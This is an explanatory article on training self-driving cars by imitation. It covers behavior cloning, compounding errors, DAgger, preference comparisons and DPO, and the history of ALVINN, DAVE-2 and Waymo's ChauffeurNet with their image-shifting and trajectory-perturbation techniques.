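# Training self-driving cars by imitating logged human driving, and why comparisons of driving clips are seldom used

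## How a car can learn from recordings, corrections or comparisons

Behavior cloning trains a self-driving car's software to copy recorded human driving. The car logs its camera and other sensor data along with what the driver did, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its output, given the same sensor data, is close to the driver's actions. Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University was steering a test vehicle this way in 1989, and most learned driving systems still begin with some version of the method. It is appealing because people can demonstrate driving but find it difficult to program by hand, as Bagnell (2015) notes in *An Invitation to Imitation*.

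Copying recorded human driving has well-known faults, but people can also teach a car through corrections or comparisons. In a correction, the software drives and a person records what they would have done instead. In a comparison, a person watches two short clips of driving and picks the better one. Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons after first training the model to imitate human text, but car developers seldom use them.

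### Copying the recording

A *policy* is the learned function that turns what the car observes into steering, speed or a planned path. The planned path is usually a *trajectory*, the car's positions at set times over the next few seconds. A *demonstration* is a recording of human driving for the policy to copy. Researchers call the driver the "expert", meaning only that the policy should match their driving.

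Suppose the recordings contain $N$ moments. At moment $i$ the car observed $o_i$, and the human's action or trajectory was $y_i$. Behavior cloning looks for the policy settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the policy's output and the loss $L$ measures how far that output is from what the human did. The notation is close to that of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of how developers refine driving policies after the copying stage. For a policy that outputs positions, $L$ can be the squared distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual choice is $L = -\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid o_i)$, which is small when the policy gives a high probability to what the human did.

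Neither version of $L$ includes a term for collisions, traffic rules or passengers, so the policy learns about them only to the extent that they affected how the human drove. Every $o_i$ in the sum also comes from a moment when a human was in control.

### Two kinds of test

The cheapest way to check a cloned policy is to set aside some recordings, feed the policy their observations and measure how far its plans fall from what the human did. This is an *open-loop test*: the plan never moves the car. The common yardstick is *average displacement error* (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted trajectory and the reference trajectory. With $K$ predicted positions $\hat p_k$ and recorded positions $p_k$,

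$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat p_k - p_k \rVert .$$

ADE is easy to compute but also easy to misread. A plan that stays half a meter to the left of the human's path has an ADE of 0.5 meters, and so does one that stays half a meter to the right, where there may be a parked truck. Yang and colleagues point to a subtler case, in which two trajectories have similar displacement errors, but in one the car brakes and accelerates hard for no reason while the other is smooth.

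In a *closed-loop test*, in simulation or on the road, the policy's actions change what it sees next. If it steers a little left, the next image comes from a little further left. The test is slower and more expensive because it needs a real car or a simulator that can produce views missing from the recording. But it is the only one of the two tests in which an error can affect what happens later.

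### How small errors grow

Cloning can fail because the policy's actions affect what the car sees next. Suppose a policy copies a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. One slightly wrong steering angle moves the car off center. The camera image now looks a little unlike anything in the recordings, so the next output is more likely to be wrong too, and the car drifts further. This mismatch between the situations in the training recordings and those created by the policy's own driving is called *covariate shift*.

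Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting damage can grow with the square of the length of the drive. To see where the square comes from, cut a drive into $T$ steps and let each step cost something between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as a step can be). Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's error rate on the human's own drives: the share of steps at which it would have chosen a different action from the human. Then:

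1. Start the policy and the human from the same place. Until the policy first chooses differently, both pass through the same situations, and these are the situations in which $\varepsilon$ was measured.
2. The chance of at least one different choice somewhere in the drive is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is $T\varepsilon$.
3. After a different choice, nothing in the training limits the damage, because the car may be somewhere that no recording went. So assume the worst, a cost of 1 at all $T$ steps.

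Multiplying the chance of trouble by its worst cost gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon ,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when the policy drives and $J(\pi^*)$ the cost when the human does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add that nobody can improve on the quadratic growth in general, because there are problems in which it really happens.

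Some numbers make this less abstract. Take a policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step, and a drive of 100 steps. The bound allows for 10 extra bad steps, which is pessimistic even if one error spoils every later step. Under that assumption step $k$ is bad whenever an error has occurred at or before it, and the chance of that is $1 - 0.999^k$. Adding up the hundred steps,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.999^k\right) \approx 4.9 .$$

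So about 4.9 steps are bad on average. (The lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, approximate this as $\varepsilon T(T-1)/2 = 4.95$.) If something corrects each error immediately, the same policy with the same error rate averages $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$ bad steps, almost fifty times fewer.

The errors are also spread unevenly across runs, which the average doesn't show. About nine in ten runs contain no error, and the other one is bad for roughly half its length, so a developer who watches only a handful may well see nothing wrong. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the uncorrected figure nearly fourfold, to 18.8, while the corrected figure doubles to 0.2.

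Real errors rarely spoil everything after them, so $T$ is better read as the time a typical error keeps causing trouble than as the length of the trip. A car that tends to drift back to the middle of its lane has a short effective $T$, and cloning may work well for it.

### Asking the expert again: DAgger

The difference between 4.9 and 0.1 comes entirely from recovery, so the obvious remedy is to teach recovery. More recordings of good driving may not do it, since good drivers seldom get into the situations from which a poor policy needs to recover. Ross and colleagues proposed instead to let the policy make its own mistakes and to ask the expert what to do about them. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), runs as follows:

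1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action they would have taken. The label goes into the data, and the policy's own action goes to the wheels.
4. Add the new examples to all the old ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

After several rounds, engineers keep the policy that does best on validation data. In the early rounds, the expert can also do some of the driving, so that a very poor first policy does not fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

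The paper tested this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human player supplied the steering. The policy was simply a weighted sum of the color values in a 25-by-19-pixel image, computed five times a second. At that rate, the 100 steps in the example above last 20 seconds. Plain cloning did not improve as the player drove more laps, because the laps were all much alike and contained little about getting back from the edge. With DAgger, which added one lap of new labels per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

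The draft textbook chapter *An Invitation to Imitation*, from *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, rules out the crude policy as the reason plain cloning failed. A policy of the same simple form could drive the track once it had the right examples, and the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings was close to its error on the training data. The cloned policy would have passed an open-loop test, yet it failed about three or four times a lap.

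The same thing happened in a second game, Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the cloned player had no examples of standing right next to one and often got stuck there.

DAgger comes with a better guarantee than cloning, though there is a condition attached. Roughly,

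$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon ,$$

plus a term that does not grow with $T$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the situations that the policies themselves reach, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a wide, flat field, for whom a misstep costs next to nothing, with a walker on a narrow mountain ridge. On the ridge $u$ can be as large as $T$, and then the bound is no better than the one for cloning. Driving has stretches of both kinds: drifting 30 centimeters in an empty lane is the field, and doing it beside an oncoming truck is closer to the ridge.

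The larger obstacle is practical. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), several of them at the self-driving company Aurora, note that labeling a running policy is hard on people because the expert has to supply quick, precise control while the vehicle does something else, as if the steering wheel were disconnected. The policy also has to get into a dangerous situation before anyone can label it, which is much riskier on a public road than in a game.

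### Whether the error has to grow

Spencer and colleagues observe that practitioners have often found plain cloning effective, so the textbook chapter's conclusion that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it" is too strong as a general rule. Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether some available policy could match the expert exactly and whether the expert's recordings cover the situations that the learner will reach.

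If the policy can match the expert exactly, enough data will drive $\varepsilon$ toward zero, leaving almost no error to compound. If it can't, and the expert never visits some of the situations the policy reaches, the developer has to go back to the expert. The authors suspect that many real problems fall in between, in what they call the Goldilocks regime, where the policy cannot match the expert exactly but the expert occasionally visits every sort of situation the policy will produce. Write $C$ for the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a situation and how often the expert did. Cloning's extra cost is then at most $TCu\varepsilon$, which grows in proportion to $T$ but can still be large when $C$ is. A developer with a good simulator can remove the factor $C$, without any new labels, by running the policy, seeing which situations it reaches, and giving more weight to the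 recordings that resemble them. This matters for driving because recordings and simulators are much easier to get than experts willing to provide the labels DAgger needs.

In 2024, however, Foster and colleagues showed that in some settings a longer task need not hurt cloning at all, provided that training uses the log-probability loss given earlier. The intuition is roughly that a longer demonstration also contains more examples, and the loss for a whole recording is the sum over its steps, so a policy that fits whole recordings very well seldom departs from them at any step. This depends on getting very close to the expert's behavior, which a car's network may be unable to do, for instance because the driver saw something that the cameras missed. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) considers the case where no available policy can match the expert. It returns to interaction,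 in which the learner runs its policy during training and so trains on the situations that the policy produces.

Steering adds another difficulty because it is continuous. A language model picks each word from a list, so it can match a person's choice exactly. If a driving policy steers 2.31 degrees where the human steered 2.30, that counts as an error, and such mismatches will occur at nearly every step. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then close to 1, which makes the bounds above useless. We instead have to measure how far the policy's action is from the human's and check whether small differences stay small as the car keeps driving.

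*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which every smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors when in control than on the recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though the expert is also smooth (it acts similarly in similar situations) and deterministic, and the system is stable, so the effect of any single nudge dies away exponentially fast. A better training algorithm does not help if it learns only from the recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy.

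The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the recordings are not enough to tell which system is real. Each expert's behavior keeps its own system steady but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it is a bad imitation. Any policy that imitates well on the recordings therefore destabilizes at least one of the systems.

In a simulation of such a system, plain cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by a random process and can represent several different options, did better. Committing to a "chunk" of four or eight actions at a time did better still. But applying no control at all beat every learned policy in the end, because the system settles down by itself.

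This result is a worst case on a system built to be hard, so it does not predict how any particular car will behave. It is more useful for showing two ways to avoid the problem. One is to use chunks or diffusion policies, which work at least on this construction. A driving policy that outputs a trajectory does something similar to chunking, but less so if the car replans many times a second and follows only the start of each plan. The other is to spread out the data. If the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough, even simple cloning keeps its errors in check. If the system is unstable and the data are not spread out, no method that uses recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in errors. Much of the engineering in driving has gone into spreading out the data, often with *perturbations*, which deliberately displace the car in a training example and provide a target that leads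 back to good driving.

Another fault is *causal confusion*, a policy's reliance on a signal that accompanies the driver's action in the recordings but does not cause it. In an example repeated in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the light can fit the recordings well by braking only when the light is already on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) concludes that giving a policy more information can make it drive worse. Spencer and colleagues, however, think causal confusion is just covariate shift.

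### Comparing two clips

Recordings and corrections both require a person to produce the right action. For a *pairwise comparison*, the person only has to judge which of two trajectories or clips shows better driving.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such answers into a training signal for game-playing programs and simulated robots. Their judges watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds over each pair. The authors chose comparisons over scores because people gave much more consistent answers that way. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to assign a number to each moment of a clip so that the totals would explain the judges' choices. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the totals for two clips, the model's probability that a judge prefers $A$ is

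$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} .$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired choices into scores. Chess ratings work in much the same way. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two clips' totals. If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, by trial and error, to get higher scores from the reward model.

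Learning from comparisons worked with surprisingly little human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. In the driving game Enduro, a car learned from roughly 1,300 comparisons to keep level with the other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this.

Comparisons also have a covariate shift problem. When the judges gave all their answers at the start of training, the policy later produced behavior unlike anything they had judged, and the reward model's scores for it could be badly wrong. One program trained this way on Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies were very long. The judging had to continue as the policy changed. Comparisons don't cure causal confusion either. *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments by Tien and colleagues on three robot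 tasks in which reward models picked up the wrong cues even from large numbers of comparisons.

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is a lot of machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way for language models to skip both. Their method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), carries over to driving if one reads $o$ as what the car observes and $y$ as a trajectory. Start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the cloned one, and look for the policy that earns the most reward $r$ without moving too far from the reference. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy then has a known form:

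$$\pi(y \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid o)\, e^{\,r(o,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(o)$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice nobody can compute it, since that would mean summing over every possible trajectory. But the equation also runs backwards, from policy to reward:

$$r(o,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid o)} + \beta \log Z(o)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both trajectories belong to the same observation, so the awkward $Z(o)$ term is the same for each and cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred trajectory and $y_l$ for the rejected one, what remains is a loss that contains only the policy and its reference:

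$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid o)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid o)} \right)$$

averaged over all the pairs. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Lowering this loss makes the preferred trajectory more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the push is strongest for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

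The cancellation works only if both trajectories start from the same situation, so two recorded clips from different streets cannot be compared this way. Because a car can drive through a given moment only once, at least one trajectory in each pair must be something the car did not do. A model or simulator has to supply that trajectory, and the judge has to imagine or watch how it would have turned out. Christiano and colleagues did not have this restriction, since their clips generally began from different states.

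"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons mainly to train behavior that people can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. It noted that where demonstrations exist, one can simply clone them. Of its reasons for using comparisons, this one fits driving least well, because most adults can show a car how to turn left. Comparisons may still be useful because, as Yang and colleagues argue, the question in traffic is often which of several workable trajectories is most appropriate. But they yield information slowly. At three to five seconds a pair, an hour of judging yields between 720 and 1,200 choices. An hour of driving, logged five times a second, yields 18,000 recorded actions, and the driver may have been making the trip anyway.

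## ALVINN and DAVE-2: steering networks trained on shifted images

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab at Carnegie Mellon. DAVE-2 steered a Lincoln MKZ around New Jersey for the chip maker NVIDIA in 2016. Each network turned a camera image into a steering direction. Their developers altered real camera images in software to teach the networks to recover from errors.

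### ALVINN's first lessons, on simulated roads

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes the first ALVINN network, which had three layers of units. Each unit held a number, and the program computed the numbers in the second and third layers from the layer before. Of the 1,217 input units, 960 held a 30-by-32-pixel video image, 256 held a coarse picture from a laser range finder, and one recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. Every input unit fed all 29 hidden units, and every hidden unit fed all 46 output units. One output unit supplied the light-or-dark signal for the next image, and the other 45 stood for steering directions, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right.

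The training target was a "hill" of nine active units, with a value of 1.00 at the correct direction, falling to 0.10 on either side. A hill is easier to learn than a single active unit because slightly different views of a road then have only slightly different target outputs.

This version learned from computer-drawn roads and did not yet copy a person. Pomerleau expected that collecting enough real images would be difficult, so he wrote a program to draw them. It had nearly 200 adjustable parameters, including the road's width and curvature, the shadows on it and the van's distance from its center. Because the program set the road's position, it could calculate the correct steering, the curve that would bring the van to the road center 7 meters ahead. Many of the drawn images therefore showed the road from an off-center van, paired with the steering that would return it to the center.

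After 40 passes through 1,200 such images, the network came within two units of the correct direction on about 90% of new simulated images. Driving the real van, it followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second, slower than a walk. Another group at Carnegie Mellon, using hand-written image processing and a faster computer, had driven the same path at twice that speed. But Pomerleau notes that the hand-written methods had taken many months to develop, while the network trained in half an hour.

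ALVINN later reached 1.8 meters per second with training on simulated roads, but these were a poor substitute for real ones. When the simulated roads curved less than the test road, the network handled sharp bends poorly. A generator that could draw several lanes or off-road terrain would have been far too complicated to write.

### Learning while a person drives

By mid-1989 Pomerleau had found that the network could learn from a human driver instead. In what he called training "on-the-fly", the input is the current camera image and the target is the driver's current steering. This is behavior cloning with almost no delay between recording and training. Pomerleau (1991) reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network learned a road in under five minutes. By then the network was also much smaller, with 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and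 30 outputs, which reduced the number of connections from about 36,600 to 4,950.

Pomerleau had two worries about training ALVINN on a person's driving. First, a good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training data would not show how to get back there after an error. This problem is covariate shift, and Ross and Bagnell bounded the effect of the compounding errors about twenty years later. Second, the camera images on a long straight stretch are nearly identical, and a network trained only on the latest ones will lose its ability to turn and go straight everywhere.

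In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) explains why he decided against asking the driver to swerve on purpose. Someone would have to switch the learning off each time the driver left the middle of the road and on again for the return, or the network would also learn to leave the road. The driver would also have to swerve in many places, which takes time and is dangerous in traffic.

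Instead, the program repeated the following cycle while the person drove normally:

1. Take one camera image and reduce it to 30 by 32 pixels.
2. Make 14 altered copies, each showing the road as it would look from a slightly different position.
3. For each copy, compute the steering that would bring the van back.
4. Put the 15 new examples into a buffer of 200, in place of 15 old ones.
5. Adjust the network with one pass through the whole buffer.

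To make an altered copy, the program assumes that the ground is flat. For each pixel of the new view, it calculates which point on the ground the pixel would show, then finds that point in the real image. Shifting the view moves nearby ground a long way across the picture but hardly moves distant ground. The 1991 paper describes seven shifts to each side in steps of 0.25 meters. Pomerleau's 1990 conference paper *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* also describes rotations, with random shifts of up to 1.25 meters and random turns of up to 6 degrees. By the time of the thesis, he had cut the largest shift to 0.6 meters.

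The steering for each copy comes from a rule called pure pursuit. It assumes that the driver was heading for a target point in the middle of the road, a distance $\ell$ ahead. From an altered position, the correct steering is the arc that leads to the same target. If driving straight ahead would miss the target by a sideways distance $d$, the radius of that arc is

$$r = \frac{\ell^2 + d^2}{2d} .$$

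On a straight road, a van that is shifted sideways by $s$ and rotated away from the road by an angle $\theta$ has $d = s\cos\theta + \ell\sin\theta$. Suppose the target is 20 meters ahead ($\ell = 20$), a distance the Navlab covered in a little over two seconds at its top speed of 20 miles per hour. A shift of half a meter with no rotation gives $d = 0.5$ and a gentle arc with a radius of 400 meters. A rotation of 3 degrees with no shift gives $d \approx 1.05$ and a radius of about 192 meters, so the rotation needs a turn about twice as sharp as the shift.

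Pomerleau found that looking ahead by the distance the van would cover in two to three seconds gave stable steering between 5 and 55 miles per hour. The rule also approximates how people steer. In an earlier study, drivers who were one meter off course at 50 kilometers per hour corrected with arcs of 511 to 1,194 meters in radius, while pure pursuit gave a radius of 594 meters.

The buffer dealt with the second worry as long as the program discarded the right examples. Discarding the oldest ones would let a long bend fill the buffer. Discarding those with the lowest error, which the network already handled well, would keep the difficult examples but also the driver's mistakes. Careless steering is hard for the network to reproduce, so an example of it would stay in the buffer until the network had learned the mistake. In the version Pomerleau published in 1991, the program therefore replaced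 the ten lowest-error examples and five others chosen at random. In the thesis he preferred a simpler rule, under which the program replaced whichever examples would bring the buffer's average steering closest to straight ahead, since left and right turns balance out over a long enough drive.

The network needed about 50 cycles, which took about five minutes at 4 miles per hour. That is roughly a third of a mile of driving, with only 50 real camera images and 700 altered ones.

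### What the shifts and the buffer contributed

The thesis reports a small test of the method's parts. Three networks trained on the same 150 meters of bicycle path, which ended in a long right turn, and then drove a different 100-meter stretch at 4 miles per hour. All three used the same number of training images.

| Training | Average position | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | Ran off the right side | – |
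| With shifts and rotations | 28.9 cm right of center | 62.7 cm |
| With shifts, rotations and buffer | 2.7 cm right of center | 14.8 cm |

Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on the right turn at the end of its training, which is the second worry and not the first, so the test is not clean evidence that a cloned policy needs recovery examples. It also included no network with a buffer but no shifts, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning to recover. It does show that the buffer mattered a great deal, even once the shifts were in place.

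With both parts in use, separate ALVINN networks learned to drive on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult intersection. A second vehicle, Navlab II, could go faster. After two miles of training on a highway, ALVINN drove for 21.2 miles in traffic at an average of 45 miles per hour. The run ended when the network failed to handle a change in the road's width and the safety driver took over.

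Training on such a short stretch of road could make a network rely on features specific to that stretch. One network learned to drive a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. In the opposite direction, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. When Pomerleau examined the network's connections, he found that it had only weak detectors for the road and relied heavily on the ditch. Shifting the images could not have prevented this, because the ditch moves along with the road in every altered copy.

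### DAVE-2: three cameras and 72 hours of driving

NVIDIA's engineers used the same idea with far more data and computing power. They named their system after DAVE, a project in which a radio-controlled model car learned to drive through a junk-filled alley and crashed about every 20 meters in complex surroundings. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes their attempt to do better on public roads.

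DAVE-2's recording car had three cameras behind the windshield, on the left, in the center and on the right. The side cameras provided two real shifted views, showing what the center camera would have seen if the car had been further to one side. Software made the shifts in between, and all the rotations, from the nearest camera's image. It drew the size of each shift or rotation from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was twice what the engineers had measured for human drivers. The finished network drove using only the center camera.

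The network output a single number, $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in meters. Using $1/r$ instead of $r$ avoids an infinite value on a straight road, where $1/r$ is zero. Left turns have negative values and right turns have positive ones. For an altered image, the target was the value that would bring the car back to the desired position and direction in two seconds, much like Pomerleau's rule. Training minimized the squared difference between the network's output and either the driver's steering or this corrected value.

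DAVE-2 had nine layers: one that normalized the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer moves the same small filter across the whole image, so it uses each of its weights many times. Because of this reuse, the network had about 27 million connections but only 250,000 parameters, still some fifty times as many as ALVINN.

By March 28, 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving. Most of the road data came from central New Jersey, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. They kept only the parts in which the driver was staying in a lane and sampled ten images per second. At that rate, all 72 hours would have yielded about 2.6 million images. They also raised the proportion of curves so that the network would not favor driving straight. ALVINN's buffer served the same purpose, but DAVE-2's developers could adjust the mix once, before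 training, because they already had all their recordings.

The DAVE-2 engineers had to rediscover that training images need rotations as well as shifts. Before they had a car that a computer could steer, they tested their ideas on a small wheeled robot. It drove a few tens of meters along a path and then drifted off, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a history of DAVE-2 and its successors under the later name PilotNet. The robot's training images contained shifts but no rotations, and the engineers suspected that it could recover from being too far to one side but not from pointing the wrong way. They added rotated images with matching steering, and the robot stayed on the path.

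### What "98% autonomous" means

Bojarski and colleagues tested each network in a simulator before taking it onto the road. The simulator replayed recorded video and altered each frame to match wherever the network had steered, so this was a closed-loop test. Whenever the simulated car got more than one meter from the lane center, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, long enough for a person to take control, center the car and restart the system. The score was

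$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{number of interventions} \times 6\ \text{seconds}}{\text{elapsed time in seconds}}\right) \times 100 .$$

In their own example, 10 interventions in 600 seconds give $(1 - 60/600) \times 100 = 90\%$.

In road tests, Bojarski and colleagues measured the share of time the car steered itself. It was about 98% on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, with no interventions.

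A percentage of time makes the system sound more independent than it was. The 90% in the example means that a person has to step in once a minute. If each intervention on the road did take six seconds, 98% means one intervention every five minutes. The simulator's test routes covered about 100 miles in three hours, and at that average speed a car travels less than three miles in five minutes. The simulated score also ignores everything that happens within the one-meter limit, so a car that wove 90 centimeters to the left and right all day would score 100%.

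NVIDIA's group later reported the average distance between required interventions, which is easier to interpret. Early versions averaged about 10 kilometers in the center lane of the parkway. By mid-2020 the best version averaged about 500 kilometers on highways, not counting places where roads split or merge. The engineers had changed nearly everything else about the system by then, so the improvement is weak evidence of how much image shifting helped.

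### Networks that read the alterations

Altering an image leaves traces, and both projects found that their networks used these traces. When ALVINN's software shifted an image to one side, it had to fill in a strip at the edge that the camera had not seen. At first it stretched nearby pixels sideways, which smeared the painted lines. The length of the smear matched the size of the shift, so it indicated the correct steering. The network learned to use it, then drove badly on the road, where there were no smears. Pomerleau changed the software to extend features along the direction of travel, which is how real lane markings run. On 100 real test images, this cut the average steering error from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

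DAVE-2's software also assumed flat ground, so it distorted anything that stood up from the road, such as poles, trees and other cars. In 2016 the team thought these distortions did little harm. In 2019, however, newer versions were scoring better in the simulator but becoming less stable on the road. Some recordings of lane changes had been included in the simulator tests by accident, and the team got a clue to the problem when networks trained only to stay in lane performed these lane changes perfectly.

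Bojarski and colleagues' explanation was that an image is least distorted when the simulated car is exactly where the recording car was. A network could therefore follow the human driver's path by steering toward undistorted images, without relying much on the road itself. To measure this, they recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right. A network that uses the road should drive in the same place both times. They scored each network from 0%, for no tendency to follow the driver's offset, to 100%, for copying it completely. Networks trained on the drivers' own paths and tuned for the simulator often scored above 50%.

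The remedy was to train the network to follow the line midway between the lane edges, which human labelers marked, instead of the driver's path. Drivers typically wander about 20 centimeters from that line, so the network could no longer find the answer by detecting that an image was undistorted. The scores fell below 5%, and the cars drove very well on the road. People still drove the car that collected the images, but strictly speaking, the network was no longer cloning their steering.

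### Only steering

Neither network chose a route. At a fork, the first ALVINN could favor two very different directions at once, one for each branch, and its steering often swung back and forth between them. Pomerleau later added a separate map module, which took the van through three intersections on a half-mile route. DAVE-2's developers had removed turns and lane changes from the training data, so a person had to take over at intersections. Forks would have been difficult even with that data, because DAVE-2 produced only one steering value. If half the recorded drivers go left and half go right, the value with the smallest squared error steers between the two roads.

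Neither network controlled speed. DAVE-2 steered in traffic while the MKZ's adaptive cruise control set the speed. To avoid obstacles, Pomerleau trained a second ALVINN network on laser range images and wrote a rule that gave it control whenever its output was a sharp turn.

Image shifting suits lane keeping because a geometric formula can give the steering correction for a car that is, for example, half a meter too far left. Nobody has to label the situation, as someone must in DAgger. There is no such formula for when to let another driver merge. Shifting a single image also leaves every other vehicle where it was, although real drivers might react to a car that had drifted toward them. Later developers who wanted a policy to handle traffic perturbed the car's whole trajectory instead of one camera image.

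## ChauffeurNet: adding synthetic mistakes to recorded driving

Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, trained a network called ChauffeurNet to drive on ordinary streets (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). Unlike ALVINN and DAVE-2, it controlled speed as well as steering, followed a chosen route, and had to deal with stop signs, traffic lights and other vehicles. They trained it on about 60 days of continuous driving, twenty times as much as DAVE-2 had. The paper reports 30 million examples, but its description of the data gives about 26 million, which matches 60 days at five examples a second.

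Even this was not enough for plain behavior cloning. On a narrow street with a parked car, the cloned network would stop behind the car or hit it, even though there was room to go around it. Bansal and colleagues got better driving by adding mistakes to the recorded paths and by penalizing the network directly for collisions and leaving the road.

### A picture drawn from above

ChauffeurNet's input was a set of top-down drawings of the scene, not camera images. A separate perception system used lasers and cameras to detect other road users and read the traffic lights, and software then drew the pictures. Each picture was 400 pixels square and covered 80 by 80 meters. The car was always at the same spot, with 64 meters shown ahead, 16 behind and 40 to each side.

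The network received several such pictures at once. One showed the road map, with lanes, curbs, crosswalks and stop signs. Others showed the speed limits, the state of the traffic lights, the car's own outline and the intended route, like the line on a phone's navigation map. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians appeared as plain boxes at their positions over the past second. The last picture showed where the car had been over the past eight seconds, as a trail of dots.

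From these the network produced a two-second trajectory of ten waypoints, 0.2 seconds apart. Each waypoint had a position, a heading and a speed. For each one, the network also predicted how likely the car's body was to cover each pixel at that moment. A separate controller turned the waypoints into steering and braking. To choose each position, the network gave every pixel a probability, and the software took the most probable one. This avoids DAVE-2's problem at forks, where a single steering value could average two good choices into a bad one.

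A drawn scene is also easy to alter. To show the network the world from half a meter further left, software redraws the map and the boxes around the new position. It does this without warping a photograph or inventing missing pixels, so it avoids the smears and distortions that revealed the correct answer in the shifted camera images of ALVINN and DAVE-2. Using a path as the output also helps, because the correct answer for a displaced car is another path, and nobody has to work out the steering and pedal commands that would produce it.

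The drawback is that the network receives only what the perception system found and the software drew. Vehicles and pedestrians are drawn as boxes, which don't show turn signals or where a pedestrian is looking.

### From a recorded path to a synthetic mistake

Bansal and colleagues made each perturbed example from a recorded one:

1. Take a recorded path and pick the point in the middle, where the car is "now".
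2. Move the car at that point by a random amount, up to half a meter forward or back and up to half a meter sideways, and turn it by up to 60 degrees.
3. Fit a smooth curve that leaves from the original start, passes through the displaced point and arrives at the original end.
4. Discard the curve if it bends too sharply to be practical.
5. Redraw the pictures from the displaced position, and use the part of the curve that leads back as the target.
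6. Give the example a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the network does not pick up a tendency to drive like the perturbed car.

The departure from the path lies in the past by the time the network has to act, so the target contains only the return.

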